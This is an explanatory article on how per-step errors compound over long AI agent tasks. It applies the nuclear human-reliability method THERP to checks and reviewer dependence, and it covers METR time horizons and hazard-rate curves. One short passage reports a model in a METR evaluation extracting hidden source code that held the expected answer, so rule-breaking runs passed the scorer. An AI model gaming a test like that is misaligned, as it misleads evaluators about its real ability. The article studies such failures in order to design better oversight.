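# How errors add up in long AI agent tasks, and where to place checks and human review

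## How small error rates add up over a long task

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by taking a sequence of actions through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reading the results. Some tasks take hundreds of actions, so even a small error rate per action can determine whether the whole task succeeds. Machines with many parts have the same problem, since one broken part can stop the whole machine. The practical questions are how errors combine, how many get repaired along the way, and where an automatic check or a human reviewer would prevent the most harm.

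*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent searching for a flight on the Delta website. At its third step, the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at the fourth it typed "SEA", Seattle's airport code, into the wrong place. It recognized the problem at the fifth step, and at the eighth it reopened the Delta site and continued the search.

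A *step* is one action by the agent together with the result it reads, so the misplaced click and the screen that followed it make one step. A *trajectory* is the full record of the steps in one run. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies context, runs the browser, stores state and schedules checks. Many engineers use "agent" loosely for the model and harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the two because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

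An *error* is a wrong step or a wrong state, which the agent or someone else may still fix. The airport code in the address bar was an error. A *failure* is a task that ends wrong. If the agent had gone on to buy a ticket from the wrong city, the task would have failed, even if the agent had reported success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise defines the outcome of a flight-booking task as whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of whether the agent reports that it has booked the flight.

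### The product rule

Suppose a task needs *n* steps, each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and any error ruins the task. The first step goes right with probability 1 − *e*, the first two with probability (1 − *e*)², and the whole task with probability

P(success) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that its chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps. For small error rates, this halfway point is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

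| Errors per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same rule gives the error rate needed to reach a target success rate. For 90% success over 1,000 steps, *e* has to be 1 − 0.9^(1/1000), or about one error in 9,500 steps. For 99% success, it has to be about one in 99,500. A few dozen runs are too few to confirm error rates this low.

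The value of *n* also needs some care. Wang and colleagues distinguish the steps a task requires from the steps a run takes, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty. Taking *n* from a struggling agent's trajectory therefore counts some of its errors twice.

The rule assumes that every error is fatal, that errors are independent of one another, and that the error rate stays constant. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) sets out these assumptions for text generation, and they carry over to agents. The first already fails in the flight search, and the cases that follow test all three.

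If errors at different steps are not independent, the success rate can be much higher or lower than the product rule gives. For a 100-step task with an average error rate of 1% per step, the product rule gives a 37% success rate. At the same error rate, if one run in a hundred went wrong at every step and the rest had no errors, 99% of runs would succeed. If no run had more than one error, every run would have exactly one, and none would succeed.

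With agents, the worry is usually a different kind of dependence, in which one mistake makes further mistakes more likely and so raises the average error rate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. The model Qwen3 30B completed 22% of long tasks, compared with the 33% predicted by extrapolating from its score on short tasks with the product rule. However, long tasks may simply have harder steps, which would also produce this gap.

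The error rate may not stay constant over a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third, and software tasks from the evaluation group METR allow a closer look at how the rate changes. Steps also differ in how much they affect whether the task succeeds. If only 10 steps in 100 carry a 1% risk of failure and the other 90 are close to safe, the chance of success is about 90%, compared with 37% if all 100 steps carried that risk.

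### LeCun's argument against language models

The rule became famous in AI through an argument about text, not agents. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at MIT, Yann LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, let *e* be the probability that any token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. LeCun concluded that such models were "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He showed the slide again in a Harvard lecture of the same title (LeCun, 2024), and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the same verdict from September 2025. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*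 (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), however, records LeCun's acknowledgement in a 2024 interview that independence between tokens is a strong assumption.

The main reply came quickly, in the comments under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The writer Gwern pointed to models that reason in text before they answer. Such a model can write a wrong result, detect the error and correct it. The probability of error rises and then falls, which cannot happen if every error is permanent.

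Another commenter reasonably found this reply incomplete, because models have to learn to correct mistakes. They learn this best from training data that show people making a mistake and then recovering from it. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, but it has far fewer records of a scientist backing out of a wrong turn halfway through a paper, because people seldom do this in public. So the reply shows that errors don't have to accumulate, but not how often a given model corrects a given kind of mistake.

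In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the other two assumptions. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend heavily on distant context, that errors on the rest become rarer as context builds up, and that errors cluster. They replace the single error rate with two, one for the few key tokens and one for the many easy ones. They concede that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula together on a single benchmark, so the shape of their curve is a conjecture. LeCun's argument has failed as a forecast, since models routinely produce long, coherent texts. But his algebra is correct, and it still describes any process in which nobody repairs the errors.

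### What repair does to the numbers

The simplest way to add repair is to suppose that a fraction *r* of errors gets fixed before doing harm. A step then ruins the task only if it introduces an error, with probability *e*, and the error goes unrepaired, with probability 1 − *r*. The rule becomes

P(success) = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

An agent with a 1% error rate at each step completes a 100-step task without error 37% of the time. If checks repair 90% of the errors, its success rate rises to 90%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% per step would have the same effect. This is why checks matter, since a good check may be much cheaper to build than a model that makes a tenth of the errors.

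Duan and colleagues provide a measured value for *r*. They found 1,403 errors in 1,259 trajectories of agents working in browsers and desktop applications, and the agents repaired 725 of them (52%) without outside help. At a 1% error rate, this value raises the formula's predicted success rate over 100 steps to about 62%. The repair rate varied widely, and in the web-only part of the data agents repaired only 66 of 201 errors. The models also date from 2025 and early 2026, and an agent can repair an error and still fail the task, so 52% is only a rough guide.

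*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) gives a much more pessimistic account, in which an agent seldom recovers from its first mistake and rarely even detects it. Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counts. Text typed in the wrong box shows up on the next screen, but a misread instruction can stay in the agent's working notes for the rest of the run without anything on the screen to contradict it. If so, *r* is high for visible slips and low for false beliefs, and an average over both is a poor guide to how often agents recover from the errors that make long tasks fail.

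The simple formula also leaves out time. Wang and colleagues use a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without repair, about 10% of runs have avoided failure after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of becoming clean again at each step, about 60% have avoided it. Contaminated runs are then repaired before they fail 25 times in 30, so *r* is 83%. With that value, the simple formula gives 61%, close to the fuller model's result. Halving the chance of repair per step lowers *r* to 71%. A slow check therefore lets some runs fail even if it would eventually have found every error.

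The *hazard rate* is the probability of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Suppose 1,000 runs start, 600 are still going after two hours, and 60 of those fail during the third. The hazard rate for the third hour is 10%, although only 6% of all the runs failed in it. Multiplying the chances of getting through each stretch, given no earlier failure, gives the chance of getting through the whole task, even if the stretches aren't independent or the hazard rate changes. The product rule is the special case in which the hazard rate at every step equals the error rate *e*. Repair makes the hazard rate lower than the error rate. If the error rate is 1% per step and 90% of errors are repaired, the hazard rate is 0.1%.

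### Human reliability analysis

Engineers studied these problems in people well before they arose with AI agents. Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how often people err in a task, such as operating a nuclear plant, and how those errors affect the system. An analyst splits a procedure into actions and gives each one a human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person gets it wrong. The analyst then adjusts that number for performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as time pressure or poor instructions. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) lists cognitive load, task complexity and environmental stressors among these factors. The analyst also considers whether one error makes another more likely and how likely each error is to be caught in time, which the simple product rule ignores. THERP, a method from the nuclear industry,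 does all this for control-room procedures. This approach fits agents well, because an agent also works through a sequence of fallible actions under conditions that someone else has set, with some chances to notice mistakes and some actions that can't be undone. However, a probability estimated for a trained operator reading a dial has no obvious relevance to a language model reading a web page, and a new model version can suddenly change an agent's error rates.

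### Checkpoints, review points and gates

Agent builders can raise the fraction of errors repaired in several ways, which are easy to confuse. One is a *checkpoint*, a saved state to which the task can return. For an agent planning a trip, it might be a copy of the itinerary from before the agent began rearranging it. A checkpoint makes an error easier to repair once somebody knows about it, but it doesn't detect errors, and it is useless if the saved copy already contains the error.

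A *review point* is a place in the task where a person or a program checks the work so far, for instance by comparing the dates in the itinerary with those the traveler asked for. Its value depends on how many errors the reviewer catches that the agent would have missed. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 6% of hazards. If the assistant misses everything the researcher misses, the figure is 20%, the same as for the researcher alone.

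A *gate* is a review point that the agent must pass before it can take a particular action. The travel agent might search for and compare flights freely, while the harness blocks the purchase until the traveler has confirmed the flight. At an ordinary review point, the agent can keep working while the reviewer reads. That is fine for a draft itinerary, but the agent could buy a nonrefundable ticket before the reviewer finds a mistake. Restoring the agent's saved state from a checkpoint doesn't reverse the payment, and Wang and colleagues warn that in current rollback frameworks a restored agent can send the same payment again.

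## The THERP method: a nuclear control-room procedure worked through

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) was the first formal method of human reliability analysis, and many later methods borrow its main ideas. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces it to a 1962 symposium led by Alan Swain, whose group at Sandia Laboratories was collecting data on human performance to make nuclear weapons assembly more reliable. Swain later adapted the method to nuclear power. The final version appeared in 1983 as Sandia's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which combines instructions for analysts with estimated error probabilities for plant tasks.

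*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) applies the whole method to a hypothetical emergency. The example is long, but one instruction from it is enough to show how the method works.

### One instruction in an emergency

A reactor has a small leak in its cooling system. The operators have diagnosed the leak correctly and completed the first urgent actions. About an hour later, they are working through a list of follow-up instructions, one of which is to keep the cooling water at least 50°F below its boiling point. An operator reads the pressure from a chart recorder and the temperature from a digital display, compares both with a graph taped to the side of a computer terminal, and adjusts heater switches to keep the readings within the limits on the graph.

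The analyst starts with a *task analysis*, a list of the actions and the likely errors in each. The analyst gets much of this information by asking an operator to talk through the procedure at the control panels. In Bell and Swain's example, the analyst learns that "verify" at this plant means checking a valve and moving it if it is in the wrong position. Another instruction involves a group of four valve switches, and a similar switch sits right beside the fourth, so the analyst adds the error of using that switch by mistake.

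The analyst lists four errors for the cooling-water instruction. The operator could forget the instruction, or misread the pressure, the temperature or the graph. The analyst leaves out turning a heater switch the wrong way, because the operator would see the effect almost immediately and could correct it.

An *event tree* puts these errors in the order they could happen. The path splits at each error, with success on the left and error on the right. Each branch has a conditional probability, the chance of that outcome given everything earlier on the path. In this example, any one of the four errors counts as a failure, so the analyst needs only the path with no errors and multiplies the probabilities along it. This is the product rule with a separate error rate for each action.

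### From table values to a prediction

Each error first gets a *nominal* HEP, a general estimate for that kind of action under normal conditions. Bell and Swain take theirs from the Handbook's tables. They put the chance of forgetting the cooling-water instruction at 1%, the value for a written procedure with more than ten instructions and no boxes to tick. The analysis covers fewer than ten of those instructions, but they use the value for the longer list because the operator has to follow all of it.

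Each nominal HEP also has uncertainty bounds, usually given as an error factor. Dividing the HEP by this factor gives the lower bound, and multiplying gives the upper one. A 1% HEP with an error factor of 3 therefore ranges from about 0.3% to 3%. Bell and Swain warn that these bounds come from judgment and are not statistical confidence limits.

Bell and Swain then adjust the error probabilities for performance shaping factors. They assume moderately high stress because the operators, though experienced, are dealing with an emergency. This doubles the chance of forgetting the instruction. It multiplies the chance of a reading error by five, because the operator has to keep monitoring changing values, which is harder under stress than a single well-defined action such as flipping a switch.

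A second operator may notice the first one's errors. Three operators are available, but the most junior leaves to adjust valves elsewhere in the plant, and one of the other two directs this work by telephone. Bell and Swain expect the operator on the telephone to rely mostly on the colleague at the panels and to catch that colleague's errors only about half the time.

| Possible error | Nominal HEP | Under stress | Second operator misses it | Error remains |
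|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the instruction | 1% | 2% | 51% | 1.0% |
| Misread the pressure | 0.6% | 3% | 51.5% | 1.5% |
| Misread the temperature | 0.1% | 0.5% | 50.25% | 0.25% |
| Misread the graph | 1% | 5% | 52.5% | 2.6% |

With the nominal HEPs alone, the operator would carry out the instruction without error 97.3% of the time. Stress lowers this to 89.9%, and a second operator's check raises it to 94.7%. The check prevents about half of the failures, but the pair under stress is still less reliable than one operator under normal conditions.

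### Alarms and clearer displays

The full control-room analysis contains 27 possible errors. The people who analyzed the plant's equipment judged that only nine would contribute to a system failure and that sixteen would not. The analysts set the other two aside for separate study because they involved actions like those in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. For the nine errors that matter, Bell and Swain calculate a 91.8% chance of success.

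Bell and Swain then add a *recovery factor*, anything that gives an error a chance to be noticed and corrected before it does harm. The operators have to switch to another water source when a storage tank runs low. If they forget to watch the tank, an alarm can still remind them. Bell and Swain assume that ten alarms are sounding by then, which gives a 5% chance that the operators don't respond to the tank alarm.

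The alarm lowers the overall chance of failure from 8.2% to 7.3%. With the alarm in place, Bell and Swain test two changes to the displays. Replacing the pressure recorder with a digital meter lowers the chance of failure to 6.0%, and making the graph easier to read lowers it to 5.5%. Both changes together lower it to 4.2%.

The alarm catches 95% of the errors it is meant to catch, but it prevents only about 9 failures per 1,000 emergencies, while the clearer graph prevents about 18. The graph makes more difference because misreading it is the most likely of the nine errors, and forgetting the tank is already fairly rare. A designer who looked only at how well each safeguard works against its own error would wrongly choose the alarm.

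Bell and Swain recommend leaving most recovery factors until late in the analysis. If an error hardly affects the plant's risk even when nobody corrects it, the analyst can ignore its recovery factors and concentrate on the accident sequences that still look dangerous. The same approach would suit an agent's task, where a team could first identify which errors would ruin the result if left uncorrected.

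### The dependence equations

The second operator's miss rate of about 50% comes from THERP's model of dependence between errors. Let *k* be the chance that a person fails at an action when it is independent of the previous one. THERP has five formulas for the chance of failing after the previous action has failed. For a checker, the previous action is the work being checked, and failing means missing the error.

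The table applies these formulas to a checker who would miss 10% of errors when working independently. The last column shows how often the cooling-water instruction would fail at each level of dependence between the two operators.

| Dependence | Chance of failing after an earlier failure | Checker with *k* = 10% misses | Cooling-water instruction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 0.4% |
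| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 23% | 1.8% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 55% | 5.3% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10.1% |

The choice of level changes the predicted failure rate by a factor of about 26, while the upper bound on a typical nominal HEP in the example is only nine times the lower bound. An analyst could estimate every individual error rate well and still get the total badly wrong by assuming that the second operator checks independently.

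The formulas also limit how much a more careful checker can lower the miss rate. At high dependence, reducing *k* from 10% to 1% lowers the miss rate only from 55% to 50.5%. Even at low dependence, a checker with a *k* of 0.1% misses 5.1% of errors. Once *k* is small, making the checker more independent lowers the miss rate far more than making it more careful.

These formulas cover only positive dependence, where one failure makes another more likely. A failure can also make another less likely, for instance if a mistake makes an operator more careful with the next action. Bell and Swain tell analysts to estimate such cases separately. They also note that dependence may differ after a success and after a failure, so one level of dependence may not fit the whole tree.

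### Choosing a level of dependence

Bell and Swain advise the analyst to check first whether the two actions are unrelated, which means zero dependence, or whether one causes the other, which means complete dependence. For cases in between, the analyst chooses low dependence if the case is close to zero, high if it is close to complete, and moderate if neither clearly fits. An analyst with data or good knowledge of the work can instead estimate how often the second action fails when the first has failed, and choose the nearest level.

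According to Bell and Swain, the Handbook also suggests high dependence between two control-room operators, and low to moderate dependence between the operators and their shift supervisor. When *k* is small, a fellow operator misses about half of the errors, while the supervisor misses roughly 5% to 15%. The supervisor misses fewer because they are less likely to follow the same line of thought.

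Later methods give the analyst more guidance. In SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP, the analyst determines the level of dependence by checking whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time and in the same place, and whether new cues appear between them. The analyst then uses THERP's formulas. SPAR-H also simplifies the other adjustments. The analyst starts with a general error probability and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as stress and available time.

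With IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts look more closely at why two failures might be linked. They identify how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action, for example by leaving less time, and then recalculate the error probability under those conditions. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra compile human error data for the IDHEAS methods in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*.

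The cause of dependence affects how to reduce it. Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, explains THERP's distinction between direct dependence, where one action affects the next, and indirect dependence, where both share an influence such as stress. Suppose an operator misreads a display and tells a colleague the wrong value. The colleague could avoid the error by reading the display before hearing the value. But if the display is hard to read, both may misread it even if they never speak.

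Boring also describes how an unnoticed error can spread. A crew that doesn't know it has made a mistake will keep acting on false assumptions, and usually only a significant break in events changes the crew's thinking. An agent with a false belief in its working notes may also keep acting on that belief.

Suppose three people act as successive safeguards, so an accident happens only if all three fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If each failure has low dependence on the one before, the chance is about 2.6 in a million, or about 2,600 times as high. No plant has enough operating experience to confirm a figure of one in a billion. A cause that nobody thought of, such as a mistaken diagnosis shared by the whole crew, could easily be more likely than that.

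Analysts therefore often set a lowest allowed value for the joint probability of several human errors. Once a calculation reaches this limit, adding another human check does not lower the estimate any further. The limit is a judgment, but it keeps analysts from rating a long series of reviewers as almost perfect just by multiplying their individual miss rates.

### Where the dependence values came from

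The main criticism of this model is that its most important numbers have little support. Yang and Park (2026) say in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that THERP's values for the degree of dependence had no documented technical basis. The Handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

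According to Boring, THERP originally applied the formulas to the small actions within one larger human failure, such as the separate readings in the cooling-water instruction. Analysts now commonly apply them between whole failures. Boring calls for research to validate the values, but doesn't argue that this use gives wrong answers.

Yang and Park begin by combining the five formulas into one. Written with the degree of dependence *a* as a fraction between 0 and 1, it is

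P(second fails, given that the first failed) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

Setting *a* to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1 gives THERP's five levels. Because *a* can also take any value in between, an experiment can estimate it directly. Let *w* be the number of trials in which the first action failed, and *m* the number in which both failed. The second action then failed in a fraction *m*/*w* of the trials where the first had failed. Putting this fraction on the left side of the formula and solving for *a* gives

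*a* = (*m* − *wk*)/(*w*(1 − *k*))

A negative result means that the second action failed less often than *k* would predict, and Yang and Park then set *a* to zero.

They applied the estimator to student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. In one pair of actions, two of 15 students failed the first action, and one of those two also failed the second. With *k* set to 0.001, the estimate is

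*a* = (1 − 2 × 0.001)/(2 × 0.999) ≈ 0.50

This matches THERP's high level. Across the eight pairs that Yang and Park give as examples, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14.3%.

However, the samples are too small to support new values for the formulas. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and only one or two students failed both actions. One of the two estimates of 100% rests on a single student. If two students fail the first action and one of them also fails the second, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1% to 99%, which is compatible with almost any level of dependence. The calculations also have a problem, since two estimates of 53% imply fractional numbers of failures, while whole numbers would give 50%.

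The choice of *k* may matter even more. Yang and Park took *k* = 0.001 from SPAR-H because they assumed that earlier actions had influenced every action in the experiment, which left no independent error rate to measure. But the students failed the first actions in these pairs in 6% to 33% of trials. If their independent error rate on the second actions was also far above 0.001, the estimates of dependence would include independent errors. In the pair with the lowest estimate, raising *k* to 10% would reduce *a* from 20% to 11%, and raising it to 20% would reduce *a* to zero.

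Yang and Park also looked for conditions that predict dependence. In their regression, estimated dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different areas of the screen, 40 points lower when they were different types of task, and 28 points higher when they required different mental activities. They suggest this increase may be because an operator diagnoses a problem and then acts on the diagnosis, so that two apparently different activities form one continuous task. The model explained only 37% of the variation, and they describe the analysis as preliminary. Still, THERP users could easily underrate the dependence between a mistaken diagnosis and the wrong action that follows directly from it.

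### How far to trust the predictions

Bell and Swain acknowledged that most of the Handbook's HEPs are extrapolations from similar tasks outside nuclear plants, and that nobody had strictly validated the models. They advised analysts to use better data whenever they could find it.

The example also leaves out some important ways to fail. It assumes that the operators have diagnosed the leak correctly, so the event tree gives only the chance that they follow the right procedure well once they have chosen it. THERP models diagnosis separately, based on how long the crew has had since the first clear sign of trouble. Analysts only occasionally consider actions that no procedure calls for. Leaving them out would be more serious for an agent with a command line, which can take many actions not covered by its instructions.

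*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC by Kelly and Boring (2009), lists a benchmarking program at Halden, Norway, from 2006 to 2010. Teams of analysts predicted how licensed crews would handle simulated accidents, and the organizers compared the predictions with what the crews did. Different teams' estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of ten or more. A later American study found large differences even between teams that used the same method. An HEP therefore depends partly on who calculates it, especially on how well that person understands what will make the task difficult.

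Comparing two designs requires less accurate probabilities than predicting how often either will fail. In the draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) judged their probabilities adequate for comparing different arrangements of equipment and procedures, and for "gross comparisons among plants". Bell and Swain's example supports this use. The clearer graph prevents more failures than the tank alarm at all five levels of dependence, even though the predicted failure rate varies more than twentyfold across those levels.

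## METR's software tasks: does the failure rate stay constant as tasks get longer?

A THERP analyst combines the error rates of individual actions to estimate the error rate for a whole task, while the evaluation group METR gives agents whole software tasks of very different lengths and records whether they succeed. If the hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far) is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If success falls more slowly than that, agents may be getting less likely to fail as they work, and it would make sense to concentrate review on the early steps.

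### How METR measures a time horizon

METR defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures this. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks have no valid human time, and METR uses an expert's estimate for those.

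An agent then attempts each task in six separate runs. A program scores the results, and human reviewers check any runs that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematics problems, gives a formula that can be rewritten as

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*T*₅₀)^β)

*t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *T*₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls around that point. The success rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of *t*. If β is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon completes half of four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

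The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

### The latest horizons

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50% success rate. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

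Horizons this long are very uncertain. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite had few very long tasks and that the best models could already do nearly all the tasks in it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it has since added longer tasks.

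The confidence intervals also omit some uncertainty, because METR treats each task's human time as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times and found that the intervals should be 14% wider. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time barely changed, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

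METR also has to decide what counts as success. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how runs in which the model broke the rules were treated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A run like that passes the automatic scorer even though a user wouldn't want the result.

### Ord's constant hazard rate

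METR's first results, from March 2025, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the gap. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate then decays exponentially, like a radioactive isotope:

S(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

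The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of its one-day tasks will complete a quarter of its two-day tasks, because it has to succeed on both days.

The formula also gives the horizon at other success rates. An agent that completes one stretch of work 80% of the time completes three in a row 51% of the time, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's figure of 15 minutes.

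Ord thought that agents might fail at a constant rate because long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to go right. That would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord's exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic, with one adjustable number instead of two. But Ord compared the curves only by eye and called for a formal test.

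### Hamilton's falling hazard rate

Gus Hamilton carried out such a test in January 2026, using a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive:

S(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*T*₅₀)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's exponential curve. The hazard rate rises with time if κ is greater than 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if κ is less than 1. Hamilton found κ values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people.

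Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. With κ = 1, it has a 1.7% chance of failing in each hour. With κ = 0.7, it has a 5.1% chance of failing in the first hour but only a 1.2% chance in the fortieth, if it gets that far. The table shows the agent's horizons at other success rates under each curve. The logistic curve in the last column has the same steepness at 40 hours as the Weibull curve with κ = 0.7.

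| Success rate | Weibull, κ = 1 | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 133 hours | 222 hours | 385 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 7.9 hours | 9.6 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 2.7 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6 minutes | 21 minutes |

Of two agents with the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower κ succeeds more often on tasks longer than that horizon and less often on shorter ones. With κ = 0.7, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/420 of it.

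METR's data do not show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted seven models better and the logistic fitted seven others better, with the logistic fitting slightly better overall. The two curves give similar predictions at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the evidence is. At 99% they can differ by more than the table shows. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the fitted Weibull gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the fitted logistic does.

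The Weibull curve can also give absurd results at high success rates. With the human value of κ, a person with a 40-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks that take about a second and a half. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would depend too much on faulty tasks. If the scorer wrongly rejects correct answers on one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

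Ord accepted Hamilton's main result in February 2026 because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A fit at least as good as the exponential's would not have been enough alone, since the Weibull includes the exponential as a special case. Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" and that their 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

### Do agents get safer as they work?

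METR's data don't fully support Ord's conclusion. The scores give one result per run and don't show when the run went wrong. An agent that fails a ten-hour task may have made the fatal mistake in the first few minutes. The curves therefore compare short tasks with long ones, not the early and late parts of the same run.

This matters because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each step, and the other half have a 5% chance. These rates never change during a task. The table follows 1,000 tasks, 500 of each kind.

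| Tasks still without a fatal error | At the start | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (0.1% per step) | 500 | 476 | 452 |
| Hard (5% per step) | 500 | 38 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 514 | 455 |

The agent survives the first 50 steps in 51% of tasks, and the next 50 in 89% of those. The average hazard rate falls from 2.6% per step to about 0.5%, even though no individual task's hazard rate falls, because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks and most of the remaining ones are easy. A Weibull curve through the two survival rates would have a κ of 0.24, even lower than Hamilton's value for people.

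Ord had noted in a footnote to the 2025 paper that every task could have a constant hazard rate even if the average falls. The same problem affects the comparison with people. METR's human curve combines people of different abilities, and ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. Either could make human success fall more slowly with task length, even if nobody becomes more reliable during a task.

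There is good evidence that METR's tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs on a task would have the same result only 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time. The figure would be about 60% if human time alone determined the chance of success and runs were independent.

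These results also show that retrying has limited benefit. If six independent attempts each had a 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. On GPT-5's tasks, the figure would be about two thirds, because the model always fails some tasks and another attempt rarely helps with those. Those tasks need a different model, better instructions or a person's help.

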